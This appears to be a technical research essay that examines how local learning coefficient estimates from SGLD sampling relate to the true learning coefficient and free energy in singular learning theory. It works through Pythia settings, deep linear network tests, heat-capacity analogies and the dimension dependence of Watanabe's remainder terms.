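Pythia's training batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so by step 90,000 a model has seen 92 million sequences, or 189 billion tokens. For the largest model in the table, d is 75 times n if n counts sequences, but 1/27 of n if n counts tokens. Counting tokens also divides λ̂/n by 2,048. The two-layer language model has fewer parameters than its 5 million sequences, so d is less than n under either count.

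The Pythia estimates use nβ = 30. The standard setting is n/log n, which is about 30 for a dataset of 150 examples and about 7 billion for the 189 billion tokens. The paper says that β = 1/log n is the only principled choice but was too small for stable estimation. A coefficient of 300 is not small relative to a dataset of 150 examples, since it is twice the number of examples.

The estimate λ̂ is 30 times the average rise in loss from the trained network to the sampled ones, so an estimate of 100 means a rise of 3.3 nats per token. In its compression experiments, the same paper sets the tolerance at 0.5 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the estimate can't exceed about 325 unless the sampled networks do worse than guessing on average. These settings could therefore return an estimate roughly in the hundreds for any badly disturbed language model, whether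 it has millions of parameters or billions.

The paper lists these values under the heading "Unrealistic values for large networks" and uses the estimates to compare checkpoints of the same model. As an independent check, the researchers compressed each model by rounding its weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.5 nats. Over a large range of checkpoints, the number of levels needed grew linearly with λ̂, with R² of at least 0.98. This is some evidence that λ̂ puts checkpoints in the right order. But both quantities increase during training, so many other measures that do the same would also correlate with compressibility.

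The compression results don't support the absolute sizes of the measured coefficients. Under the paper's approximate formula, describing the weights to within a loss tolerance δ takes about λ·log₂(1/δ) bits. With λ = 300 and δ = 0.5, that is 300 bits, or less than 40 bytes, for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Nobody can compress a language model that far. Either the true λ is much larger than 300, or most of the description length comes from the constant that the formula omits, which belongs to the remainder in the free energy expansion.

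### How well do estimates match known coefficients?

Deep linear networks are the main test of the estimator because their exact learning coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues generated random networks with roughly a thousand to a hundred million parameters and ran the estimator both at the true weights and at weights found by ordinary training. In both cases, the estimates were close to the theoretical values across the whole range of network sizes.

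The comparison used the global learning coefficient, which is the smallest of the local ones, but the estimator ran at randomly chosen minima whose local coefficients could be larger. Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed this flaw by constructing minima with known local coefficients. They tested five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters, using a million data points and β = 1/log n.

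Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adjust the step separately for each weight, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by their true coefficients.

Accuracy also depended on the type of minimum. In networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at typical minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. For these tests they chose the step size that gave each sampler the best average accuracy, which requires already knowing the true coefficients.

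The estimator's success on linear networks with 100 times as many parameters as data points may not carry over to image classifiers, because the linear networks have enough data to determine the function they compute. A network with 2,200 inputs and 2,200 outputs computes a linear map, which 2,200 independent examples determine completely if there is no noise. With a million examples and independent inputs, the sample loss stays within about 10 percent of the population loss at every setting of the weights. The sampler therefore explores nearly the same landscape as the population loss, even though d is far larger than n and λ may be too. There is no such guarantee for a classifier trained on 60,000 labels.

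The settings also differ greatly between the linear networks and the rest:

| Experiment | nβ | Pull γ | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest linear networks | 72,400 | 1 | 50,000 |
| ResNet18 | 4,620 | 1 | 2,500–3,000 |
| ReLU network on MNIST | 5,450 | 100 | 400 |
| Regression transformer | 67 | 67 | 5,000 |
| Two-layer language model | 22 | 100 | 200 |
| Pythia | 30 | 300 | 100–200 |

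In the linear networks, the pull halves the weight of a direction only if its curvature is below about 0.00001, but in the Pythia experiments it does so for any curvature below 10. Good results in the linear networks are therefore weak evidence for the Pythia experiments.

In linear networks, λ is always half the number of independent constraints that define the set of solutions near the minimum. It can be smaller in other models, so Hitchcock and Hoogland caution against extrapolating from the linear case.

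### Where the estimator fails

The most obvious failure is a negative estimate, since a learning coefficient is always positive. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) notes that λ̂ is positive if w* is a local minimum of the training loss. A negative value therefore means that the chain reached a lower loss than at w*, either because w* was not a minimum or because the chain escaped to a better basin. Smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull toward w* can prevent this, but each can also keep the chain from exploring enough. In the ResNet experiments, Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent estimates by hand, and report that these were rare.

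Other failures are harder to spot. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated coefficients for single attention heads in a four-layer transformer, for which no exact values are available. When the steps were too large, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers, whereas RMSPropSGLD failed visibly. Hoogland and colleagues found that settings that work at the end of training can diverge at earlier checkpoints, so calibrating once isn't enough for a whole training run.

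The chains may also be too short. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a rival way to measure the volume around a trained network, says that SGLD-based estimators need many passes through the data to settle. Each Pythia chain processes at most 6,400 of the tens of millions of sequences used in training.

We can't yet tell from theory when an SGLD chain is long enough. The existing proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient of the loss to grow no faster than linearly as the weights move away. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this condition fails for networks with two or more layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider SGLD's success on these networks an open theoretical problem.

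The local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined at a local minimum of the population loss, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) says that trained language models are unlikely to be at one. The paper calls it "quite surprising that LLC estimation works at all" and suggests that the weights may instead be close to a minimum of a simpler loss, made up of the patterns the model has already learned. In that case, the estimate λ̂ would describe the geometry of this simpler loss, and the λ in Watanabe's expansion for the full loss could be different.

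## What does the estimate measure at a finite sample size?

The estimate λ̂ is the slope of a free energy at one temperature, whereas λ is the value this slope approaches in a limit. Even a perfect sampler, with endless chains, tiny steps and no batch noise, would therefore not generally return λ.

### The estimate as a slope

Define the free energy at inverse temperature β, measured from the loss at the trained weights w*:

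F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβ(L_n(w) − L_n(w*))) φ(w) dw.

In the usual estimator, the prior φ is the Gaussian pull centred on w*, with variance 1/γ in every direction. The prior must integrate to 1, so F(0) = 0. F(1) = F_n − n·L_n(w*), where F_n is the free energy. People approximate this penalty by λ log n.

Differentiating the logarithm brings down the quantity in the exponent, averaged over the tempered posterior:

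dF/dβ = n·(average of L_n at temperature β − L_n(w*)).

Watanabe uses this derivative to prove that exactly one β between 0 and 1 makes the posterior average of n·L_n equal to the free energy. Multiply both sides by β. The right-hand side becomes the definition of λ̂, and β·dF/dβ is the derivative with respect to log β, so

λ̂(β) = dF/d log β.

Integrating from any β0 up to 1 gives

F(1) = F(β0) + ∫ λ̂(β) dβ/β.

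Both equations are exact for every n and every d. They don't require an analytic loss, and w* doesn't have to be a minimum.

In the identity, the integral of dβ/β from 1/n to 1 is log n, so multiplying one estimate by log n gives the penalty if λ̂ is constant over that range and F(1/n) is negligible. (Errors in these two assumptions could also cancel.) With a million data points, log β ranges from −13.8 to 0, and the standard estimator measures λ̂ only at log β = −2.6.

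Watanabe also proves how the slope approaches λ. At β = 1/log n, and with the loss measured from the population minimiser w0, his theorem amounts to

λ̂ = λ + U_n·√(λ/(2 log n)) + O_p(1)/log n,

where U_n is random with mean zero. If the model can represent the truth, the variance of U_n is below 1. For λ = 100 and a million data points, the middle term therefore has a standard deviation of at most 1.9, which is harmless. The last term, like the remainder in the free energy expansion, has no explicit bound.

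### A small slope with an enormous limit

The following example has a billion parameters, each of which matters a little less than the one before. Let

K(w) = Σ w_i²/i², with i running from 1 to d = 10^9,

and put a standard normal prior on every coordinate. Take n = 10^6 and use the population loss, so that n and β enter only through their product.

The integral splits into one factor per coordinate, as in the flat-direction model. Coordinate i contributes (1 + 2n/i²)^(−1/2), which gives

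F = (1/2) Σ log(1 + 2n/i²).

Differentiating with respect to log n gives the slope:

slope = Σ n/(i² + 2n).

A coordinate with i² far below 2n contributes almost 1/2, and one with i² far above 2n contributes almost nothing. The change happens around i = √(2n), or about 1,414. Write a for √(2n). Extending the sum to infinity changes it by only 0.001, and a standard series then gives

slope = (πa − 1)/4 ≈ 1,110.

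The free energy also has a closed form, because the infinite product of (1 + a²/i²) equals sinh(πa)/(πa). Taking half the logarithm gives

F ≈ (πa − log(2πa))/2 ≈ 2,217 nats.

Multiplying the slope by log n gives about 15,340 nats, seven times the actual penalty. Every coordinate has positive curvature, so the model is regular and its learning coefficient λ is d/2, or 500 million. The term λ log n is then 6.9 billion nats, about three million times the actual penalty.

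In this example λ is d/2, the full value for a regular model of this size, but the estimate is 1,110, which is 450,000 times smaller than d/2 and 900 times smaller than n. A researcher who saw only the estimate could mistake it for strong support for the second step of the argument, which says that λ is tiny. The next table covers the same loss from high temperature to low.

| nβ | Where this value comes from | Slope | Free energy | Slope × log(nβ) |
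|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | The Pythia setting | 5.8 | 10.2 | 20 |
| 72,382 | β = 1/log n for a million data points | 299 | 594 | 3,340 |
| 1 million | β = 1 for a million data points | 1,110 | 2,217 | 15,340 |
| 5 × 10^17 | The last coordinate starts to count | 393 million | 1.13 billion | 16 billion |

Over most of this range the slope is about 1.11·√(nβ) and the free energy is about twice the slope. If the curvature fell off as i^(−p), the free energy would be roughly p times the slope, as long as many coordinates contributed substantially to the slope. The ratio of free energy to slope therefore depends on how the curvatures are distributed, and a single estimate of the slope can't determine it. The slope comes within 1 percent of λ only at about 1.7 × 10^19 data points.

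Even if no real network has this loss, the example shows that the estimate can be small when λ is enormous, and that even the correct slope at the correct n can give a free energy that is off by a factor of seven.

### Heat capacities and frozen directions

This kind of slope resembles heat capacity, the rate at which a body's energy rises with its temperature. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) treats the sample size as an inverse temperature and the loss as an energy. It defines the counterpart of heat capacity as a "learning capacity", which measures how fast the expected loss on a new data point falls as the sample grows. For large samples, the learning capacity equals d/2 in a regular model and λ in a singular one.

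The value d/2 corresponds to the equipartition theorem, which assigns half a unit of heat capacity to each degree of freedom of a gas. Real materials often have less, because some degrees of freedom are frozen at a given temperature. The statistical version is easy to compute for a normal distribution with an unknown mean in D dimensions and a normal prior. LaMont and Wiggins obtain a learning capacity of

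D/(2(1 + n0/n)²),

where n0 is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. When n is far below n0, the prior still determines the mean and the capacity is close to zero. In the power-law example, coordinate i has n0 = i²/2. At a million data points all but a few thousand of the billion coordinates are frozen in this sense.

Freezing can also happen at large sample sizes. LaMont and Wiggins restrict the mean to whole numbers and set the noise variance to 15. While many whole numbers remain plausible, the capacity is D/2, just as for a continuous mean. Once only one remains plausible, which happens when n is well above 15, the capacity drops to zero. A slope measured at one sample size can therefore be above its large-sample limit as well as below it.

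Singularities reduce the capacity too. LaMont and Wiggins fit a mixture of two exponential decays, which has three free parameters, to 100 observations. The capacity is 1.5 when the two components are clearly different and equally common. When the true distribution has only one component, the capacity falls to 0.61.

The variance of the loss provides a second estimate from the same chain. Differentiating λ̂ once more gives

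dλ̂/d log β = λ̂ − C,

where C is β² times the posterior variance of n·L_n, the direct analogue of heat capacity. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, builds on a proof by Toru Imai that C, like λ̂, converges to λ under the usual assumptions. At a finite sample size the two can differ, and the difference is the rate at which λ̂ is changing. In the power-law example C is 555, half of λ̂, so a researcher who computed both would know at once that the slope was still rising.

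Agreement between the two is less informative. Cai computes both for K = u²v², which has λ = 1/2, at nβ = 10,000 with a Gaussian pull of standard deviation 2 centred near the crossing. Numerical integration gives 0.430 for the mean-based estimate and 0.425 for the variance-based one. The slope is changing by only 0.005 per factor of e, yet it is still 14 percent below its limit. For a pull centred exactly on the crossing, with standard deviation h, Cai derives

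λ̂ ≈ 1/2 − 1/(log(16nβh⁴) − 0.577).

With h = 2, this comes within 1 percent of 1/2 only when nβ reaches about 5 × 10^84. The log log n term in the expansion causes the delay, even though the model has just two parameters.

Batch noise complicates the comparison for neural networks because it inflates the variance of the loss. Cai evaluates each sampled network on several independent batches and subtracts the variance due to noise. In five fully connected networks trained on MNIST for 100 epochs, noise made up 59 percent of the raw variance. The corrected variance-based estimate averaged 228, against 373 for the mean-based estimate. If the chains had sampled exactly, λ̂ would have been rising at a rate of about 145 for each e-fold increase in β. But Cai's chains are finite and their steps are not infinitesimal, so this is only a hint that the slope isn't constant.

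Estimates can also be small when they come from many trained networks instead of from sampling around one. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, train 100 networks at each of about 15 sample sizes and differentiate the held-out loss. With 50,000 training images, they find a capacity of 609, with an uncertainty of 560, for a network with 78,902 weights on MNIST. A residual network with 298,542 weights has a capacity of 5,805 on CIFAR-10. These numbers are also slopes, and they grow with the sample size.

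The heat analogy has also led to confusion between two variances. Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, identifies specific heat with Watanabe's singular fluctuation, which governs the gap between training and test loss. The proof replaces the variance of the total log-likelihood with the sum of the variances at individual data points, which leaves out the covariances between data points. For a normal distribution with unknown mean, known variance and a flat prior, the variance of the total is 1/2, while the sum of the individual variances is about 1. Only the variance of the total is the heat capacity C that converges to λ.

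### Why n/2 appears when there are more weights than data

Raising β has the same effect as adding data when the loss is the population loss. With a real sample, it only gives more weight to the same n data points, so it can't constrain a direction in weight space that none of them constrains, as new data could.

Take a network that outputs one number per input and fits n targets exactly at w*. Use the squared loss

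L_n(w) = (1/2n) Σ (f(x_i, w) − y_i)².

Call the errors r_i = f(x_i, w) − y_i. Their derivatives with respect to the weights form the Jacobian, a matrix with n rows and d columns. Suppose its rank is n, so that a small change in the weights can adjust each output separately. By the implicit function theorem, the errors r_1, …, r_n can then serve as n of the d coordinates near w*. In these coordinates,

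n·L_n = (1/2) Σ r_i²,

and the other d − n coordinates have no effect. This is the flat-direction model again, with n active coordinates. If the prior is smooth and positive at w*, the sample loss has a learning coefficient of exactly n/2 and multiplicity 1, however many weights the network has. Chen and colleagues have the corresponding result for a quadratic loss: if its matrix of second derivatives has rank K, the learning capacity is K/2.

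An estimate below d/2 is therefore expected when d exceeds n. It follows from counting equations and would occur even if the network had learned nothing. The calculation does not depend on the label values, so a network that memorises random targets has the same coefficient as one that has learned a real rule, provided both Jacobians have rank n.

Under these assumptions, if an estimate is far below n/2, the sampler must be failing to resolve most of the n directions, because of a high temperature, a strong pull or a short chain. Degeneracy of the sample loss at w* can't explain the low estimate, because the same calculation shows that the coefficient there is n/2. The estimate may still be useful as a count of the directions that matter at that temperature, but it describes the loss at one scale and not in the limit, as λ does.

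The MNIST network with an estimate of about 1,000 would have a coefficient of 300,000 if it fitted ten outputs exactly on 60,000 images under squared error. But the network was a classifier whose loss has no minimum at finite weights, so 300,000 isn't a prediction for it. Images that it classifies with near certainty also hardly constrain the weights. Even so, interpreting 1,000 as the exponent of that network's loss would first require showing that the sampler can detect the remaining directions in weight space.

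We can compare all the quantities in a linear regression with 1,000 weights, 100 data points, independent standard normal inputs and noise of variance 1. The population loss is half the squared distance to the true weights plus a constant, so its learning coefficient λ is 500. The learning coefficient of the sample loss is 50 at every exact fit. With a pull of strength 1 and β = 1/log n, an ideal sampler returns an estimate of about 49.7 on average. This is about a tenth of the population coefficient, and it depends on the number of data points rather than on any simplicity in the model.

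Even the free energy can't be recovered by multiplying λ̂ by log n. With the same Gaussian prior, F(1) is about 343 nats, while λ̂ log n gives 229 and λ log n gives 2,303. The estimate λ̂ stays close to 50 over a wide range of temperatures, so the discrepancy here comes from where that range begins. Each input vector has a squared length of about d = 1,000, the number of weights, so the data start to constrain the weights at β of about 1/1,000. The penalty is therefore roughly 50 log d, or 345 nats, with d in the logarithm where the expansion has n.

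### Trained weights are not population minima

The local learning coefficient is defined at a local minimum of the population loss, but in practice Lau and colleagues use weights that minimise the training loss. They acknowledge that this uses the data twice, once to choose w* and once to measure how much the loss rises around it, and report no adverse effects in their experiments.

When d is larger than n, substituting the sample loss for the population loss can change what the estimator measures. In the regression example, the population loss has a single minimum, at the true weights. The exact fits to the sample form a flat space of dimension 900, which does not contain the true weights because the labels are noisy. The population loss has a nonzero gradient at every exact fit, so the local learning coefficient is not defined there. The estimator still returns about 49.7, which is correct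 for the sample loss.

A trained network may not minimise the training loss. Cai calculates both estimates for an exactly linear loss with gradient g and a Gaussian pull towards the trained weights with standard deviation h. The mean-based estimate is −(nβ)²h²|g|², and the variance-based estimate is the same size but positive. Neither measures curvature, because a linear loss has none. In the MNIST runs, the mean-based estimate averaged about −3,160 after the first epoch.

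A positive estimate can contain the same error. Suppose the loss at w* is 0.01 nats above the lowest loss nearby. With nβ = 5,450, which Lau and colleagues used for their MNIST network, the estimate is then about 55 lower than if the loss were measured from that minimum. The variance-based version avoids this error because adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, but a slope in the loss still affects that version.

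### Rare patterns the estimate can miss

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet partly explain what the estimator measures for language models when w* is not a population minimum. They arrange the probabilities of continuations given contexts as a matrix and apply a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size, that they call modes. One mode they find in real text links contexts such as "in response" and "in order" to the continuation "to".

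Rare patterns tend to be small. For example, if a context always has the same continuation, and that continuation never follows any other context, the pattern's size is the square root of the context's probability. Removing every pattern smaller than some cutoff leaves a simplified distribution with the same large-scale structure.

Their theorem compares two runs of the estimator, one on the original distribution and one on the simplified distribution, with the same random noise. It assumes that, everywhere the chains go, removing the small patterns changes the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B. For constant step sizes, the two estimates then differ by at most about

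nβQA/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB,

with high probability for large enough samples and batches. Here Q bounds the gradient of the loss and M bounds its curvature. If A and B are small enough, the estimator can't distinguish the two distributions, and λ̂ describes the simplified one.

The assumption about gradients is plausible for a model with limited capacity, because a network that can memorise only so many word pairs has little gradient towards learning more. The bound also grows with the inverse temperature β, so keeping the two estimates equally close at a larger β requires smaller A and B, which generally means removing fewer patterns. Chen and Murfet therefore describe β as setting the resolution of the measurement. At a higher β, rarer word pairs can start to affect the estimate, much as further coordinates start to contribute in the power-law example.

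The theorem requires nβM to be smaller than γ, which is a demanding condition. For experiments on Pythia-6.9B with nβ = 10 and γ = 300, the curvature must be below 30 in every direction. Chen and Murfet found no measurements for large transformers, but they cite a small trained image network whose largest curvature was about 150.

Where the condition holds, the pull also removes more than half of what every quadratic direction should contribute to the estimate. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so an estimator that doesn't meet it may also miss rare patterns. If it does, λ̂ for a language model could be small even when λ for the full distribution of text is much larger, and λ̂ would rise as a larger β or more data made the estimate sensitive to more of that distribution.

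## Why do the remainder terms depend on the number of parameters?

Even an exact value of a network's learning coefficient would not determine its free energy, because Watanabe's expansion also contains the remainder R_n. The theorem guarantees only that R_n stays bounded in probability as n grows while the model stays fixed.

### What uniformity in dimension would require

Watanabe's theorem covers each model separately. In a family with one model for each number of parameters d, the bound M on the remainder and the sample size N beyond which it holds may therefore both depend on d. A bound that is uniform in dimension would use the same M and N for every d.

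For example, an error of d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points, shrinks to zero as n grows with d fixed. But if the networks always have ten times as many parameters as data points, the error stays at 10 for every n. Convergence at each fixed d therefore does not bound the error when d grows with n.

The argument from small learning coefficients only needs the remainder to be at most Cλ, with the same constant C for every number of parameters d. This is weaker than full uniformity in d, but Watanabe's theorem doesn't prove it either.

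Katsevich (2024), in *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions*, explains the problem for ordinary Laplace approximations. The coefficients in the expansion are constants when d is fixed, because the function in the integral is fixed too. When d grows, the function has to change, if only because it takes more arguments, so the coefficients can grow with d. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, raise a similar concern about singular models. They say that the O_p(1) term gives no explicit control at a finite sample size, and that the arguments behind it don't directly apply when d is much larger than n.

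Troiani and Murfet prove a bound that holds for every dataset, every n and every d, provided the model meets their computability conditions. They construct a program that prints random data by sampling parameters on an ever finer grid. The probability that it prints a given dataset is within a factor of e^(π²/6) of the marginal likelihood, so the two logs differ by at most π²/6 ≈ 1.64 nats. The dimension affects only how fine the grid must be. But to get from the marginal likelihood to λ log n they use Watanabe's theorem, which reintroduces a remainder that is O_p(1) for fixed d.

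### The constant and the prior

Leave sampling noise aside for now, so that the penalty is minus the log of the prior average of exp(−nK). If c is the constant in the volume law, then

−log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = λ log n − (m−1) log log n − log c − log Γ(λ+1) + a term that vanishes as n grows.

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For any given λ and m, c can be arbitrarily small.

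For example, take one weight u, uniform between −1 and 1, and d − 1 further parameters v_i, uniform between 0 and 1, that amplify it:

K = u² · exp(2(v_1 + … + v_(d−1))).

The loss vanishes exactly when u = 0, whatever the amplifiers are, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 for every d. But each amplifier makes the loss more sensitive to u. For ε up to 1, the condition K ≤ ε restricts |u| to at most √ε · exp(−v_1 − … − v_(d−1)). Averaging over the amplifiers gives

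V(ε) = √ε · (1 − 1/e)^(d−1).

Each amplifier multiplies the volume by 0.632 and so adds 0.459 nats to the penalty. With 1,000 amplifiers and a million data points, the penalty is 466 nats, of which λ log n accounts for only 7.

The remainder in this model is large, but not because of slow convergence, since the volume law is exact for every ε up to 1. The remainder falls below a tenth of λ log n only once n reaches about 10^4,000. The flat-direction model, in which the expansion worked for every d, doesn't have this problem because its idle parameters have no effect anywhere, while the amplifiers have no effect only at the optimum.

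The prior density also affects the constant. In a regular model, the remainder contains −log φ(w0). Suppose each weight has an independent normal prior centred on zero and the best weights are close to zero. Raising the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 then adds about 2.3 nats per weight, as long as there is enough data to determine every weight. For a million weights, that adds about 2.3 million nats without changing λ or m.

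In singular models, the prior matters along the whole set of optimal parameters. Lin, in *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning*, integrates exp(−nxy) over a square whose sides run from 0 to M. The result is

(1/n)(log n + 2 log M + 0.577),

plus an error that is exponentially small in nM². Dividing by the area M² gives the average under a uniform prior. For every M, λ = 1 and m = 2, but the constant in the free energy contains 2 log M, or log M for each coordinate. With d coordinates multiplied together, it contains d log M.

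Published bounds also have constants that grow with the size of the model. Wang and Yang study matrix completion, the problem of filling in a large table from noisy observations of some of its entries. They model a d1 × d2 table as the product of a d1 × H matrix and an H × d2 matrix, and the true table has rank r. Their bound on the prediction error contains λ log n plus a constant of order H²(d1 + d2) log(r·d1·d2), ignoring a factor inside the logarithm that depends on the noise and the range of the entries.

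For a 1,000 × 1,000 table with H = 10 and r = 2, their formula gives λ = 5,982. With 100,000 observations, λ log n is about 69,000, while the expression for the constant is about 2.9 million. The constant is only an upper bound, so the true remainder may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't show that λ controls it. For ReLU networks, Wang and Yang say only that the constant does not depend on n.

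### Patches and copies

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) describes the coordinate change that Watanabe's proof uses to turn K into a product of powers. Finitely many patches cover the parameter space, each a copy of the cube [0,1]^d. On each patch, K equals u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the prior density, adjusted for the change of coordinates, equals b(u)·u_1^(h_1) ⋯ u_d^(h_d) for some positive function b. The coefficient λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) on any patch, and m is the largest number of coordinates that share this value on a single patch.

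The free energy integral is a sum over the patches. Because the parameter space is compact, the number of patches is finite, and b has a positive minimum and a finite maximum on each. Compactness does not bound the number of patches, or the minimum and maximum of b, in terms of the number of parameters d.

For the bowl K = |w|², a standard change of coordinates uses d patches, one for each coordinate that might be the largest. On each patch, b is (1 + Σu_j²)^(−d/2) up to a constant factor, where the sum runs over the other d − 1 coordinates. This expression varies between 1 and d^(−d/2). For d = 100 that is a factor of 10^100, so even in this simple case a proof that replaced b by its extreme values could lose up to 230 nats. This loss would come from the method of proof, because the integral doesn't depend on how we divide the space into patches.

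Separate copies of a solution, by contrast, change the free energy. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 distinct units, reordering the units gives 1,000! settings of the weights that compute the same function. If the prior treats all the units alike and the copies lie far enough apart, the integral over the whole space is 1,000! times the integral around one copy. The global free energy is then about 5,900 nats lower than the local one, although λ and m are the same for both.

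### Noise in the sample

The remainder also contains a random term, which comes from using a finite sample instead of the population. In a regular model, according to Levine, the whole remainder converges to C − ½χ²_d, where C is a constant and χ²_d is a sum of d squared standard normal variables. The random term appears because the best-fitting weights also fit the noise in the sample, so they fit the sample better than the true weights do, by an average of half a nat per weight. This term has mean −d/2 and standard deviation √(d/2), so with a million weights it is about −500,000, give or take 700.

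This rules out uniformity in d, but it doesn't refute the argument from small coefficients. In a regular model λ is d/2, so the random term is about as large as λ, and a remainder of that size is consistent with the argument.

When d exceeds n, however, the limiting formula fails. In the earlier regression with 1,000 weights and 100 data points, ½χ²_1000 is about 500. But the squared noise in 100 observations adds up to only about 100, so no choice of weights can fit the data more than about 50 nats better than the true weights. Even the fit term n·L_n(w0), which is supposed to dominate the expansion, is only about 142 nats.

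The random term therefore can't stay negligible in such a regression. It is about −d/2 while n is much larger than d. Once the weights outnumber the data and can fit every observation, it levels off near −n/2, which is proportional to n, like the fit term, whereas the theorem treats the random term as bounded.

In a singular model, the limit is usually not a chi-squared variable. Watanabe writes the sample version of nK as

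nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) · A_n(w),

where A_n is a random function with mean zero. On the set of optimal parameters, A_n has the form 0/0 and is undefined. The change of coordinates removes this problem, and A_n then converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values are jointly normal. The remainder depends on this whole function.

The proof requires A_n to converge uniformly over the parameter set. Wang and Yang note that such results implicitly require control of metric entropy, the log of the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the set. In regular models with d parameters, it typically grows like d log(1/ε), so d enters the proof even if it doesn't affect λ. The random term itself can still be small, as in the flat-direction model, where it involves only the r active coordinates.

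### A product of coordinates

The multiplicity m can be as large as d, and each unit increase in m lowers the expansion by log log n, which is about 2.6 nats at a million data points. Large multiplicities arise when parameters multiply one another. Watanabe notes that if K is a product of functions of separate parameters with independent priors, its learning coefficient is the smallest of the factors' coefficients. All factors that tie for the smallest coefficient contribute to m.

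Let

K(w) = w_1² · w_2² ⋯ w_d²,

with every coordinate uniform between 0 and 1. This is the excess loss of a linear network with d layers of one unit each when the target is zero (for inputs with mean square 2 and normal noise of variance 1). The integral of K^z over the cube is 1/(2z + 1)^d, which has a pole of order d at −1/2. So λ = 1/2 and m = d for every d.

We can find the volume exactly. If w_i is uniform between 0 and 1, then −log w_i has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum T of d such variables has a Gamma(d, 1) distribution, with mean d and standard deviation √d. Since K = e^(−2T), the condition K ≤ ε means that T ≥ ½ log(1/ε). A Gamma(d, 1) variable exceeds x with probability e^(−x) Σ x^k/k!, where k runs from 0 to d − 1. Therefore

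V(ε) = √ε · Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} (½ log 1/ε)^k / k!

for every ε between 0 and 1. As ε goes to 0, the last term of the sum dominates, which gives the constant c = 1/(2^(d−1) (d−1)!). Lin's calculation for a product of unsquared coordinates produces the same factorial.

For d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the term λ log n is 6.9 nats, the log log term is −260, and the constant −log c − log Γ(3/2) is about 428. The penalty is their sum, 175 nats.

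The true penalty is almost zero. Because e^(−x) is at least 1 − x, the average of exp(−nK) is at least 1 minus n times the average of K. The average of K is 3^(−100), so the penalty is at most about 2 × 10^(−42) nats. The table shows how large n must be before the expansion works.

| n | λ log n − (m−1) log log n | The same plus the constant | True penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | −253 | 175 | 0.00 |
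| e^200 ≈ 7 × 10^86 | −425 | 3.3 | 0.74 |
| 10^200 | −377 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| 10^1,000 | 385 | 812.7 | 812.6 |

The expansion fails because typical points in the cube have extremely small losses. T is usually near 100, so K is usually near e^(−200), or about 10^(−87). With a million data points, such a loss is indistinguishable from zero, so the data rule out almost none of the cube. With ε = 1/n, the volume law predicts that parameters with K ≤ ε fill about 10^(−76) of the cube, but they actually fill all but about 10^(−77) of it. The law becomes accurate only when ε is far below e^(−2d), so n must be far above e^(2d).

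Sampling noise makes no practical difference, because at typical weights the network's output is about e^(−100) times its input.

The expansion is also far from the true penalty when weights can exceed 1 and so need not shrink the signal at every layer. Suppose the weights are uniform between 0 and e ≈ 2.718, so that their logarithms average zero and a typical K is near 1. At a million data points, the true penalty is then about 1.5 nats. The first two terms of the expansion still give −253 nats, and adding the constant, which is now 100 nats larger, gives 275 nats.

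The failure also occurs with far fewer than a hundred weights. With ten weights between 0 and 1 and a million data points, the true penalty is about 0.2 nats, but λ log n − (m−1) log log n is −16.7.

The remainder can therefore be large even when the true λ is tiny. In the model with a hundred weights, λ is exactly 1/2, but the remainder is 253 nats at a million data points and approaches 428 as n grows. The missing premise, that the remainder is at most Cλ, would hold here only if C were at least 500, and C would have to be larger still for larger d. The remainder falls below a tenth of λ log n only when n reaches about 10^3,700.

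The example also shows that the expansion can fail even with more data than parameters, since it fails here with 10,000 data points per weight. In the flat-direction model, the expansion can be accurate with far more parameters than data. For the product, accuracy depends on how log n compares with 2d, so the necessary sample size is exponential in the number of parameters. This is the worst case that *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* describes.

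The remainders don't necessarily cancel when two solutions are compared. A single weight with K = w² also has λ = 1/2, but its multiplicity is 1. At a million data points, the expansion without its remainder favours the product of a hundred weights over the single weight by 260 nats, but the true difference is 7 nats. The product's remainder is 253 nats, while the single weight's is about 0.1.

The same post also objects that singularities are fragile, because a slight imperfection in the architecture or data can remove them. In this model, adding 10^(−50)·|w|² to the product of a hundred squares gives the loss a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and raises λ from 1/2 to 50. The added term is still negligible at a million data points, so knowing λ exactly doesn't help to predict this model's behavior at realistic sample sizes.

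### Uniform estimates for singular integrals

Mathematicians outside statistics have studied when estimates for such integrals and volumes hold uniformly. In the results below, "uniformly" means over a family of functions, and the dimension is either fixed or appears in the constants.

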